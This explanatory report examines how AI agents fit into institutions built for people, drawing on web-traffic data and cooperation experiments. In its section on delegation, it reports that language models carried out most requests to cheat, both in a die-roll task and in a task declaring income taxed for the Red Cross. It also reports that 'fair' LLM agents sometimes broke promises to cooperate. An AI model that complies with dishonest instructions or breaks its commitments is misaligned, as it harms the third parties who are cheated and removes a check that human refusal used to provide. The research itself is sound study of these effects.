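# Norms for institutions shared by people and AI agents

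## What changes when AI agents join institutions built for people

People made the rules of shops, roads, financial markets and online forums for other people. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision, now take part in all of these institutions. Some of the rules work as well on agents as on people, but others don't work on agents at all. Companies, researchers and legislators therefore have to decide which rules to keep and whether agents should have rules of their own.

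Suppose someone asks an agent to buy running shoes online for under $100. The agent opens the sites of thirty shops, compares prices and sizes, and orders the cheapest pair that fits. The shops designed these sites for people, who would look at the banner and might buy something extra. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes how an agent skips the styling and pictures and clicks no ads. To press a button, it has to parse the page's code, guess which button is the right one and simulate a click. But the agent is buying for a paying customer, so a shop that blocks it loses that customer.

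A shop that also earns money from advertising has the opposite worry, because an agent's visit can bring a sale to one part of the business but lose money for the part that sells ads. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker argue that an ad on a page shows that the owner wanted a person to look at it. They write for Cloudflare, which filters traffic between websites and their visitors, and they announced that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block agents from pages with ads on sites newly joining its network.

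### Agents, principals and norms

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions, with little or no human approval of each step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, in this case the shopper. The operator runs the agent, and the developer is the company that built the model or system it runs on. One party can hold several roles. A shopper who runs an agent on a laptop is both principal and operator, while someone who uses the assistant in a company's app is only the principal. The roles matter because trusting one party is not a reason to trust another. Lee and Becker point out that a single platform may run automations for thousands of operators, and a site owner who trusts the platform may never have heard of most of them.

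Economists and lawyers used the word "agent" long before software developers did. They meant brokers, insurance agents and others who act for someone else and may not do quite what that person wanted. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*. They argue that the human remains the principal and the software exercises delegated authority. Anyone who deals with the software will want to know whose authority it has, how far that authority extends and when it expires.

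Social scientists define an institution as a lasting set of rules that shapes how people deal with one another, together with whatever keeps those rules in force. Some of the rules are laws or terms of service. Many are norms, which people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of those who don't. People join the back of a queue because everyone else is queueing and because pushing in earns them angry looks. The norm weakens if either expectation fails. People are less willing to wait when half the crowd walks straight to the front, or when nobody minds pushing in.

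An agent doesn't have expectations of others in the ordinary way. It waits its turn if its developer trained it to or its operator told it to. The people around it do have expectations, and they revise them. When shoppers notice that agents empty the shelves the moment stock appears, they stop believing that others take turns, even if every human in the shop still does. The effect on their sense of obligation is less clear. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect a machine to cooperate but feel less bound to cooperate in return, which they present as a hypothesis to test.

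People and agents form a mixed population when they take part in the same institution and affect one another, even if they are not working together. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a driverless car, which shares no destination with the drivers and pedestrians it meets but has to avoid colliding with them. Much of the coordination in such settings comes from norms. Gal and Grosz leave the choice of those norms to the societies that use the systems, not to the engineers.

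### How much of the traffic comes from agents

Published figures for AI agents' share of web traffic are easy to misread because they can include every kind of bot. In June 2026, SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* reported, from Cloudflare's data, that agents generated 57.4% of web traffic and people 42.6%. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, likewise wrote that "agent traffic" had crossed a threshold, citing as evidence that more than half of traffic was non-human. Most AI bots are crawlers, which copy pages in bulk to build a search index or train a model, with no user waiting for the result.

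The "more than half" figure also depends on what is counted. *The Great Divergence* (Weiss, 2026), an analysis of Cloudflare data for the first quarter of 2026, reports that bots made 30.5% of all web traffic but over 50% of requests for HTML pages, the documents that hold a page's text. The gap probably arises because a person's browser fetches dozens of images, scripts and fonts along with each page, whereas most bots fetch only the text. By September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) put the automated share of traffic reaching its customers' sites at more than half and named AI agents as the fastest-growing part. But *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), which used Cloudflare's October figures for all requests, put the bot share at 39.3%.

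Elbeyoglu also grouped requests from AI bots by purpose and calculated how often servers returned "403 Forbidden", the standard refusal, for each group.

| Purpose of the bot | Share of AI-bot requests, October 2026 | Share refused with a 403 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | 43.6% | 18.1% |
| Mixed (search index and training) | 39.3% | 5.5% |
| AI search | 11.6% | 19.8% |
| Fetching a page for a user who has just asked something | 3.9% | 34.9% |
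| Undeclared | 1.5% | not given |

The refusal rates leave out six countries whose data looked distorted. Bots working for a user at that moment made about 4% of AI-bot requests, and most of them only fetch a page so that a chatbot can answer a question. Agents that click, fill in forms and buy things are rarer still. Weiss put them at 0.16% of traffic from verified bots, meaning those whose identity Cloudflare has checked. Even if every bot were verified, these agents would make about 0.05% of all web requests.

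Growth from this small base has been very fast. Cloudflare recorded a more than fifteenfold rise in page fetches on users' behalf during 2025. HUMAN Security, a security firm, found that traffic from agents that take actions grew about eightyfold in a year (Fortune, 2026). These agents still made only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in the firm's 2025 data, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*. All these counts are probably too low, by an unknown amount, because an agent that drives an ordinary browser on its user's computer can look much like the user. Cloudflare's numbers also cover only the sites on its network, a little over a fifth of the web, and the company sells tools for blocking and charging bots.

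### The human limits behind ordinary rules

Even in small numbers, AI agents reveal that many rules work only because people have certain limits, which nobody had needed to write down.

Some rules work only because people get bored or run short of time, and AI agents are much less limited in these ways. Most websites let visitors read as many pages as they like, which costs the owner little because a person stops after a dozen or so, but software keeps going. Galilee and colleagues found that much of the traffic from well-behaved bots on Cloudflare's network, billions of requests, consists of refetching pages that have not changed. The site owner and the bot's operator both pay for these requests, and neither benefits. Complaint procedures have the same weakness, since a company can promise to answer every complaint in full as long as each one takes a person an evening to write, but agents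 could send more than it can answer.

People also do one thing at a time. That is why a rate limit, a cap on how many requests an account or network address may make in a given period, can be set well above what any customer needs and still catch abuse. With agents, the cap can both miss abuse and block legitimate customers. One principal can run fifty agents from fifty addresses, each of them under the cap. An assistant's servers may also send requests for thousands of separate customers from a handful of addresses, and the cap then blocks them all as if they were a single visitor making too many requests. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) attributes the difficulty to intermediaries, because the server receives a request from the agent's infrastructure and can no longer identify the user behind it. Restaurants that take bookings without a deposit have a related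 problem, since they have always relied on each person being able to eat at only one table at a time, and an agent can book several.

AI agents make it easier for one person to pose as many. Free trials, review scores, online polls and limits of two per customer all rely on each person having only one account. A cheat could always open a second account, but creating a thousand convincing ones, each with its own history, took more work than the reward usually justified until agents could do it. Agents also cause problems for software companies that charge per seat, meaning per human user. Galilee and colleagues observe that this pricing breaks down when the user is a program, presumably because one program can do the work of many people. Somebody still has to pay for the computing behind every request, so a small fee or deposit may discourage people from making thousands of copies of an agent.

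Penalties work only on those with something to lose. A forum member who is banned loses years of reputation and the company of people they know, but an agent loses nothing it would miss, and its operator can start a new one under another name the same afternoon. An effective penalty therefore has to reach a person or company able to change the agent. Lee and Becker describe a scheme that attempts this, in which a bot that breaks site owners' stated terms for reusing their content loses its "Verified" status with Cloudflare, and with it access to a large part of the web. That should worry a company with a well-known crawler but will hardly trouble an operator who never sought the status. Lee and Becker concede that the scheme may not extend beyond those "who can afford to be identifiable".

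Even a ban that hurts is useless if the banned party can come back unrecognised. Shopkeepers know faces, and forum moderators come to know a troublemaker's style. On the web, a program identifies itself with a line of text called the User-Agent header, which can contain any text. Bots may have exploited this in Turkey. In October 2026, 91.7% of AI-bot requests to sites there carried the name of Googlebot, Google's crawler. Servers refused 58.3% of all AI-bot requests to those sites, although the worldwide refusal rate for Googlebot was 3.7%. Elbeyoglu offers two explanations, which the header alone cannot distinguish: impostors were using a name that most sites let in, or a few large Turkish sites were turning the real Googlebot away.

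### Capability, predictability and accountability

Boredom, doing one thing at a time and the difficulty of duplication all limit how much a participant can do and how fast. Rules that contain a number are the most affected by differences in these limits between people and AI agents, because someone chose the number with a person's pace in mind.

Predictability is how well the other participants can foresee what an agent will do. Drivers and negotiators predict each other's next move partly by asking what they would do themselves, but that guess may be badly wrong when the other party is software. An agent can be more regular than any person, but it can also, as Komaitis and Chowdhury say, navigate a digital environment by steps its operator never scripted. Having many similar agents makes this worse in a way that has no close human parallel. If thousands of shoppers use agents built on one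 model, a misreading that one customer might have made is repeated by thousands of agents in the same minute.

Accountability concerns who answers for a breach and whether a penalty will change what happens next time. Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that an agent's ability to operate alone gives it no moral or legal standing, so responsibility stays with the people and organisations that set its goals and granted its permissions. They worry that when an action passes through several agents, platforms and tools, investigators may be able to trace every step and still find nobody who has to answer for the result.

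Which of the three differences matters most depends on the setting. Drivers who share a road with a self-driving car care most about what it will do next. In an online poll, the number of copies of an agent can decide the result, and in a contract, the other side mostly wants to know whom to sue.

### Exclude agents, admit them, or write separate rules

An institution can keep agents out, let them in under the rules people follow, or let them in under different rules.

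Many websites already exclude AI agents, perhaps unintentionally. In October 2026, websites refused bots fetching a page for a waiting user nearly twice as often as they refused training crawlers, even though the user might be a customer. Some of the refused bots will have been impostors. Other refusals probably came from broad firewall rules that block all traffic from an AI company, whatever its purpose.

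An AI agent that nobody notices joins an institution under the same rules as people by default. An institution can also adopt this policy deliberately. Galilee and colleagues imagine a nonprofit data provider that sets one rate limit for people and bots, and lets anyone who exceeds it pay for the extra load.

Websites can now set separate rules for agents fairly easily. Cloudflare lets site owners choose an access policy for each of the leading personal agents. A site can also use WebMCP, a proposed standard, to give agents a separate interface that lists the actions they may take, so they don't have to search the page for buttons. Rules can also vary within one institution. For example, a shop might welcome agents at the checkout but keep them off pages that carry ads.

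Two of the three choices require telling agents and people apart. A shop can apply one rule to every visitor without knowing which are agents, but it cannot exclude agents or set separate terms for them unless they identify themselves or unintentionally reveal what they are. Agent credentials, which are digital proofs of which agent is acting and who runs it, are one way for agents to identify themselves. They don't help a shop detect an agent that presents no credentials and passes for a person.

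## How people treat a machine partner in cooperation experiments

Once agents have to identify themselves, people know when they are dealing with one and may treat it differently from a person. Researchers measure the difference by paying people to play simple games with a partner described as either human or machine. People often cooperate less with the machine. This drop is called the machine penalty, and Yasseri and colleagues describe it as a recurrent finding. But several recent experiments found no penalty, and comparing them with the earlier ones gives some idea of what causes it.

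### Two games that measure cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used a version in which each player gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other does, because defecting earns 100 instead of 70 against a cooperator and 30 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 30 when they could have had 70.

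*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) uses a public goods game in which four players each receive 100 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally among all four, including anyone who gave nothing. A player who contributes c tokens to a pot of T therefore ends the round with 100 − c + 1.5T/4 tokens.

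| Who contributes all 100 tokens | Pot after multiplying | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four players | 600 | 150 | – |
| Three players | 450 | 112.5 | 212.5 |
| One player | 150 | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | 100 |

Each token in the pot becomes 1.5 tokens, which are split equally among the four players. The giver gets back 0.375, a net loss of 0.625, and the other three players gain 1.125 between them. Selfish players give nothing, so a group of them finishes with 100 tokens each instead of the 150 they would have if everyone gave everything. People usually give some of their tokens but not all. Many give a fair amount at first and then adjust to what the others give, which is roughly how a norm works outside the laboratory.

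### The size of the machine penalty

Karpus and colleagues had each participant play a single game against either an anonymous person or an AI agent. They set the AI to cooperate as often as human players had in the same position. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a person and 36% with the AI.

The gap was much wider in a trust game, where the players move in turn. The first player can end the game at once, with 30 points each, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and a selfish split that gives them 100 and the first player nothing. The second player risks nothing by being generous, because the first player has already moved. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when the first player was a person, but only 34% did so when it was an AI. This result is more convincing than the one from the prisoner's dilemma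 because the gap is significant on either a one-sided or a two-sided test. The difference in the prisoner's dilemma is significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that any difference will go against the machine.

Games with many rounds are harder to interpret, because a program that plays clumsily can reduce cooperation through its moves alone. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, avoided this problem by using only human players. Their 1,988 American participants played 20 rounds of a public goods game in groups of four, and in some groups the experimenters falsely told each participant that the other three were machines. Any difference in cooperation between these groups and the others therefore had to come from what participants believed.

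In each round, participants had 20 units to keep or put into a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6. The experimenters also varied what players could see and do between rounds. A player spent 4 units to reward another player with 12 or to punish them by taking 12 away.

| What players could see or do after each round | How much less they gave when they believed their partners were machines (95% interval, in units) |
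|---|---|
| See the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player gave | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See what each gave, and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See what each gave, and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See what each gave, and reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

When players could see only the total contributed, the gap in contributions between the two kinds of group was between 12% and 20% of what each player could give. Rewards alone and punishments alone raised contributions in both kinds of group but did not close the gap. It closed only when players could use both rewards and punishments.

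Makovi and colleagues suggest an explanation they had not predicted. When only rewards were available, people who thought they were playing with machines cut their contributions after receiving two or three rewards, as if to find out how little they could give and still be rewarded. They stopped doing this when the other players could also punish them. Punishment was used in only 2% to 4% of opportunities, so people were probably responding to the threat of it. The gap between contributions to people and to supposed machines may also have closed partly because people gave less to other people. Having both tools instead of only one raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 units, while contributions to people fell by about 1 unit, though that fall could be chance.

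Designers have tried to increase cooperation with robots by giving them eyes or emotional displays, and Makovi and colleagues judge that these haven't worked very well. Letting a machine pass for a person can work, but it conflicts with rules that require disclosing that it is a machine.

### Lower expectations or less guilt

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect less cooperation in return, or because they feel less guilty about taking advantage of them. If low expectations are the cause, people who run an agent should be able to increase cooperation by showing that it has a record of good conduct. But if people cooperate less because they feel less guilt, a reputation for kindness could attract those who want to exploit the agent.

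To separate these explanations, Karpus and colleagues asked participants to predict their partner's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, 59% expected a person to cooperate and 52% expected the AI to, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with a person but only 54% with the AI. Second players in the trust game were just as confident in the AI as in a person, but exploited it far more often. These results fit the hypothesis from Yasseri and colleagues that people feel less bound to return a machine's cooperation.

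Karpus and colleagues used a stag hunt to test another possible explanation, that people simply like to beat machines. In this game, a player who defects against a cooperator wins by 50 points to 0 but makes less money than by cooperating, which would have earned 100 points. Participants cooperated with the AI about as often as with people (80% vs. 86%), which suggests that they exploited it in the other games for the money.

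The evidence on guilt comes mainly from a comparison of Japan and the United States. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with the earlier American data. In Japan, 56% of second players in the trust game returned an AI's cooperation and 66% returned a person's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rates were almost identical, at 42% with an AI and 41% with a person. After the game, participants who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt from 0 to 6. The average was 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States, although Americans did feel bad about exploiting a human. Expectations don't explain the difference between the countries, because the Americans were, if anything, slightly more confident that the AI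 would cooperate.

The paper's claim that exploitation of machines is absent in Japan is a little too strong. When the researchers combined the two games, Japanese participants still cooperated somewhat less with the AI than with people, 61% against 69%. That could be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a real but modest difference. The guilt scores come only from people who chose to exploit their partner, and those who would have felt worst about it presumably cooperated. The scores are consistent with guilt as the cause but don't prove it.

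*Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019) cites a brain-imaging study in which unfair offers from a person produced stronger activity in a brain region associated with negative emotion than unfair offers from a machine did.

Some of the missing guilt may depend on whether a person receives the machine's winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, varied what 1,198 participants knew about who received a machine's winnings. People were much more generous, and more inclined to return a favour, when they knew that a human would get the money than when they knew that nobody would. They showed little generosity when they were not told. More than 160 earlier studies had handled the machine's winnings in very different ways, which may be one reason their results are hard to reconcile.

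When a seller cheats a shopping agent, the person it is buying for loses money. But the seller sees only software and may not think of that person. A label that names the person might therefore protect the agent better than one that only identifies it as a machine, although none of these experiments compared the two.

### Trust earned by keeping norms towards machines

People also behave well because others are watching and will trust them more for it. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) examines this in five studies with 7,917 people. In the game, a helper decides whether to split some money equally with a beneficiary who has none. A punisher watches and can give up a quarter of their own money to destroy half of a selfish helper's. A trustor then learns what one of them did and decides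 how much money to send that player. The experimenters triple the amount, and the player chooses how much to return. The share that trustors send measures their trust. Bots can take any role except trustor.

Among human helpers, 86% shared when the beneficiary was a person and 59% shared when it was a bot. Sharing with a bot also did less for a helper's reputation. Trustors sent 68% of their money to someone who had shared with a person and 14% to someone who had refused, a difference of 54 percentage points. When the beneficiary was a bot, they sent 63% and 27%, a difference of 36 points. The difference was smaller mostly because trustors were more lenient towards people who had refused to share with a bot. Punishers were also more lenient, punishing 27% of those who refused a bot, compared with 48% of those who refused a person. They had little reason to punish more, because punishing someone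 for refusing a bot earned them only 5 points of trust, compared with 21 when the victim was a person.

People were much less lenient when the bot had the money to share. They punished 42% of selfish bots and 48% of selfish people, with no clear difference. A bot that shared earned 45 points of trust, somewhat less than a person but more than a person earned by sharing with a bot. People therefore expected bots to follow the norm of sharing, but did much less to enforce it on bots' behalf. On a forum, members might report an agent that breaks the rules almost as readily as a person, but ignore someone who abuses an agent.

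The helpers' explanations are consistent with this. When the beneficiary was human, 47% of participants cited a moral or ethical principle as a reason for their decision, compared with 21% when it was a bot.

Makovi and colleagues argue that part of the problem is uncertainty about what others approve of. Trustors who believed that most people favoured sharing rewarded it with more trust. The researchers then told some trustors that a large majority thought helpers should share. In one study, this message raised the trust bots earned by sharing with people from 44 points to 55, but had no clear effect on the trust people earned by sharing with bots. In a follow-up with new groups, it raised the trust people earned by sharing with bots from 37 points to 46, but not the trust bots earned by sharing with people. The researchers excluded anyone who disbelieved the message. People who believe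 an experimenter may be more trusting to begin with, so the true effect could be smaller.

### A mixed group in which the label made no difference

Mutzner and colleagues expected to find a machine penalty but didn't. They put three people in each group with one bot, which they described as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. Depending on the group, the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round. After each of the ten rounds, participants saw only the group's total and their own earnings. Under both labels, they gave 40 to 50 tokens at the start and 30 to 40 by the end. On average, the 236 participants gave 0.4 tokens less when the label was AI, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more.

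Because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, the researchers added an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size. They chose 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player had, and the data ruled out anything larger in either direction. They hadn't registered this test in advance. They also treated members of the same group as independent, although all of them were reacting to the same totals, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider. Even so, they would have been unlikely to miss a penalty of 12% to 20%, like the one in the groups of supposed machines.

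The researchers' main explanation is that participants saw only totals. Because nobody could tell which player had been mean or generous, people responded to the group and had little reason to use the label. The researchers also suggest that the human majority may have weakened any reaction to the AI.

The 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues favours the second idea. Some of their groups also saw only totals, and the penalty still appeared when participants believed that all three partners were machines. It did not clearly grow when participants could see what each player gave. But when the experimenters said that only one or two partners were machines, participants gave as much as people in all-human groups did. This comparison was exploratory and covered only groups that saw totals, so hiding individual contributions may still matter when people and machines play together.

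Human company might help because, under the rules of the game, anyone who holds back tokens takes money from every other player, so a participant can't short-change the AI without short-changing the people too. If guilt towards people keeps contributions up, one other human in the group might be enough to preserve that guilt.

The experiment has other limits. The bots followed fixed scripts and never spoke. The stakes were also tiny. With 1,500 tokens worth £1, a participant who kept all 100 tokens instead of giving them gained about 4p a round. Forty-four people, or 18.6%, doubted that the group was made up as described. Excluding them raised the estimated advantage of the human label from about 1 token to about 3, but this larger difference could still be due to chance.

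The bot's behaviour also mattered surprisingly little. Participants gave about as much alongside a free-riding bot as alongside a fully generous one, even though a bot that gives everything raises the total from 120 to 220 tokens when three people give 40 each. People who hardly react to a difference that large might not react to a label either, and they might behave quite differently where they can watch each participant closely.

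Mutzner and colleagues cite a two-player result consistent with theirs. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 people play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and cooperation did not differ significantly between the two labels. Neither group totals nor a human majority can explain the lack of a significant difference, because each participant had only one partner.

### Partners that can talk

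Most of this evidence predates conversational AI. Makovi and colleagues finished collecting the data for their 2025 paper in November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and described the machines to participants only as computer programs that make decisions. In newer experiments, participants are told that their partner is a language model. These experiments test how a person treats an AI when they face it alone, see its every move and can talk to it. They don't repeat the mixed-group design, so they can't establish why the label made no difference in mixed groups.

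In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so players could retaliate if their partner defected. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single chat before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. People who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person.

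That is the opposite of a penalty, but several things besides the label could have produced it. GPT-5.2 nearly always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so it was a more reliable partner than most people. The human pairs played at a different university and had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. By the last three games, the 8-point difference was no longer distinguishable from chance. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show whether people penalized the silent AI and conversation then removed that penalty.

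People used different strategies with the AI than with other people, even when they cooperated just as much. With a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants played this way with people and almost none did with the AI. With the AI, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever it did, though the two strategies produce the same moves as long as nobody defects.

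Conversation alone wasn't enough to overcome the machine penalty in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,152 students in China and told half of them whether their partners were human or machine. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and the two briefly exchanged messages before each choice. The AI partners ran on GPT-4 and were instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Fair agents considered both the joint result and their own, giving slightly more weight to their own.

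In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students cooperated with only the fair agents as much as they did with human partners. They rated the cooperative agents, which kept every promise, as more trustworthy than people, but cooperated with them less. All three kinds of agent easily got students to agree to cooperate, but students broke these agreements more often than those they made with one another. The fair agents sometimes broke their word too, mostly to avoid a loss or an unequal result. Wang and colleagues think this made them seem more like people, who cooperate on condition that others do too, but the data show only that occasional broken promises and higher cooperation went together.

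Students also guessed how often others in their position had cooperated, and these guesses predicted their own choices better than anything else in the survey. With fair agents, they thought most others cooperated. With always-cooperative agents, their guesses split between people who would return the favour and people who would take advantage of it.

The risk of retaliation may explain why a dependable partner did well in one experiment and badly in the other. Someone who cheated GPT-5.2 was likely to meet it again in the next round, and it punished a defection for longer than people did. A student who cheated an always-cooperative agent moved on to a new partner and faced no retaliation.

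## How machine participants change the way people treat one another

A bot or robot that joins a group can change how the human members treat one another, including members who never interact with it. People can also act through a machine, and some have it do things they wouldn't do in person. Experiments on both effects have found benefits as well as harm.

### Slightly random bots in a colouring game

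In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis recruited 4,000 people for an online game with 20 players in each network. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only the colours of the players directly linked to them. The group won when no two linked players had the same colour. Everyone then got a bonus, which was smaller the longer the group took and fell to zero after five minutes. All the players wanted the same outcome, so the game tests coordination rather than generosity.

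Groups can get stuck in this game even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are linked and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Neither gains by switching, because every colour clashes with somebody. If Ann turns orange anyway, she stops clashing with Ben and starts clashing with her orange neighbour, Carl. But if Carl's other neighbours are all purple, he can turn green and end the clash, so Ann's apparent mistake helps the group.

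In most sessions, three bots secretly took the place of three people. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot checked its neighbours and switched to the rarest colour among them. Some bots always did this, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers put the bots in the positions with the most links, the positions with the fewest, or anywhere.

People playing without bots solved the puzzle in 20 of 30 sessions, with a median time of 232 seconds. When bots that acted randomly 10% of the time held the best-connected positions, groups solved it in 17 of 20 sessions, with a median of 103 seconds. Bots in the same positions that never acted randomly removed many clashes but left the group stuck longer on the rest. Bots that acted randomly 30% of the time got groups unstuck but caused too many new clashes.

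This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that clearly beat the all-human groups. Making nine comparisons raises the odds that at least one will succeed by chance, so a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0056. The p-value was 0.015 in the main test and 0.005 when the researchers allowed for how many solutions each network had, so the benefit is probably real. The evidence that bots must sit at the centre is weaker. With 30%-random bots at the edges, the median time was only 71 seconds, although six of those 20 groups never finished and the difference from all-human groups could be due to chance.

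The bots also changed how people played with other people. People near bots that never acted randomly took fewer risks and got stuck more often. Bots that acted randomly 10% of the time made well-connected people slightly more experimental and people at the edges of the network less experimental. Persistent conflicts then resolved faster across the network, even between people who had no link to a bot.

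People didn't appreciate this help. The more randomly a bot acted, the less satisfied its neighbours were with it. An operator who chose bots by customer ratings would therefore have picked the ones that never acted randomly, which were less helpful.

Shirado and Christakis also ran 20 sessions in which labels showed players which neighbours were bots. Groups took 153 seconds, compared with 103 without labels. The difference could be due to chance, but 20 sessions are too few to rule out a real slowdown. One player in these sessions reported changing colour repeatedly so that the bots could resolve their other clashes.

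In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people play a public goods game, in which cooperation usually declines over time. When bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60% to 79%. Shirado and Christakis report that the bots worked even when people knew they were bots.

### A robot that apologised and told jokes

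Machines can also change how people talk to each other. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups of three people played a railway-building game with a small humanoid robot. A round succeeded only if all four players completed their track, and the experimenters arranged for each player, including the robot, to fail twice. After each round, the robot stayed silent in some groups and gave a neutral progress report in others. In the remaining groups, the "vulnerable" condition, it admitted its mistakes ("Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round"), told stories about itself or made bad jokes.

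People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked for an average of 254 seconds each during the game, about twice as long as those with the neutral robot (124 seconds) or the silent one (120 seconds). They talked mostly to each other. They also described their groups as more positive and fun, but not more supportive.

People shared the conversation more evenly when the robot talked, whether or not it expressed vulnerability. On a scale where 0 means everyone in the group talked equally, the average was 0.14 with either talking robot and 0.25 with the silent one. The apologies, stories and jokes made people talk more, but plain progress reports were enough to make the conversation more even. Because the vulnerable robot mixed all three kinds of remark, the experiment can't show whether admitting mistakes mattered more than joking. It also doesn't show whether the extra conversation helped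 the groups build railways.

Support from a machine can also lead people to support each other less. *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members* describes an experiment in which a robot gave verbal support to the outsider in a team with two insiders. The outsider spoke more, but the insiders encouraged the outsider less often with small signs of attention such as "yeah" and "mm-hm". They may have felt that the robot was already doing this for them. If so, members of a forum might stop welcoming newcomers once an agent does it.

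### Asking a machine to cheat

When a person delegates a task to an agent, the agent's actions may affect people who never deal with the person who instructed it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people become less honest when they delegate in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die showed. The true rolls added up to 35, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

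Some participants reported the die rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report them and instructed it by writing a rule for each number ("if the die shows 2, report 2"), choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest | 95% interval when they had to delegate | 95% interval when they chose to delegate |
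|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, without a machine | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Writing a rule for each number | about 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Choosing example reports | about 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| Setting a goal on a dial | about 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

The first row shows the two comparison groups, which reported their own rolls.

Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Writing "if the die shows 2, report 6" means spelling out a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit only expresses a preference and leaves the method to the machine. This can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people had to write explicit rules, which the researchers hadn't expected.

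The 15% figure slightly overstates the cheating, because six of the dial's seven settings counted as some degree of cheating. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls, and when they changed the dial's labels.

Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language. When participants wrote their own instructions for the die-roll task, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules. They didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a second task, participants declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They told machines to declare slightly less of this income than they told people to (82.9% versus 85.0%).

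The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they followed these instructions. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. A manager who wants false figures has to find an employee willing to enter them, and some employees refuse. Delegating the work to language models weakens this safeguard, which institutions have had without planning it.

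All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, but the attempts to stop the cheating are still instructive. General reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the models. The most effective method was to end the user's message with a statement that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Somebody has to foresee the particular form of cheating to write such a prohibition.

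### Delegation towards a shared goal

Delegating to artificial agents may encourage prosocial behavior when people need each other to succeed. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a six-player game in which each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units by the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

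A fair share is 2 units a round, or 20 in total, which leaves each player with 20. A player who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference by giving 24 each. But if nobody gives anything, each player has only a 10% chance of keeping 40 units, which averages out to 4.

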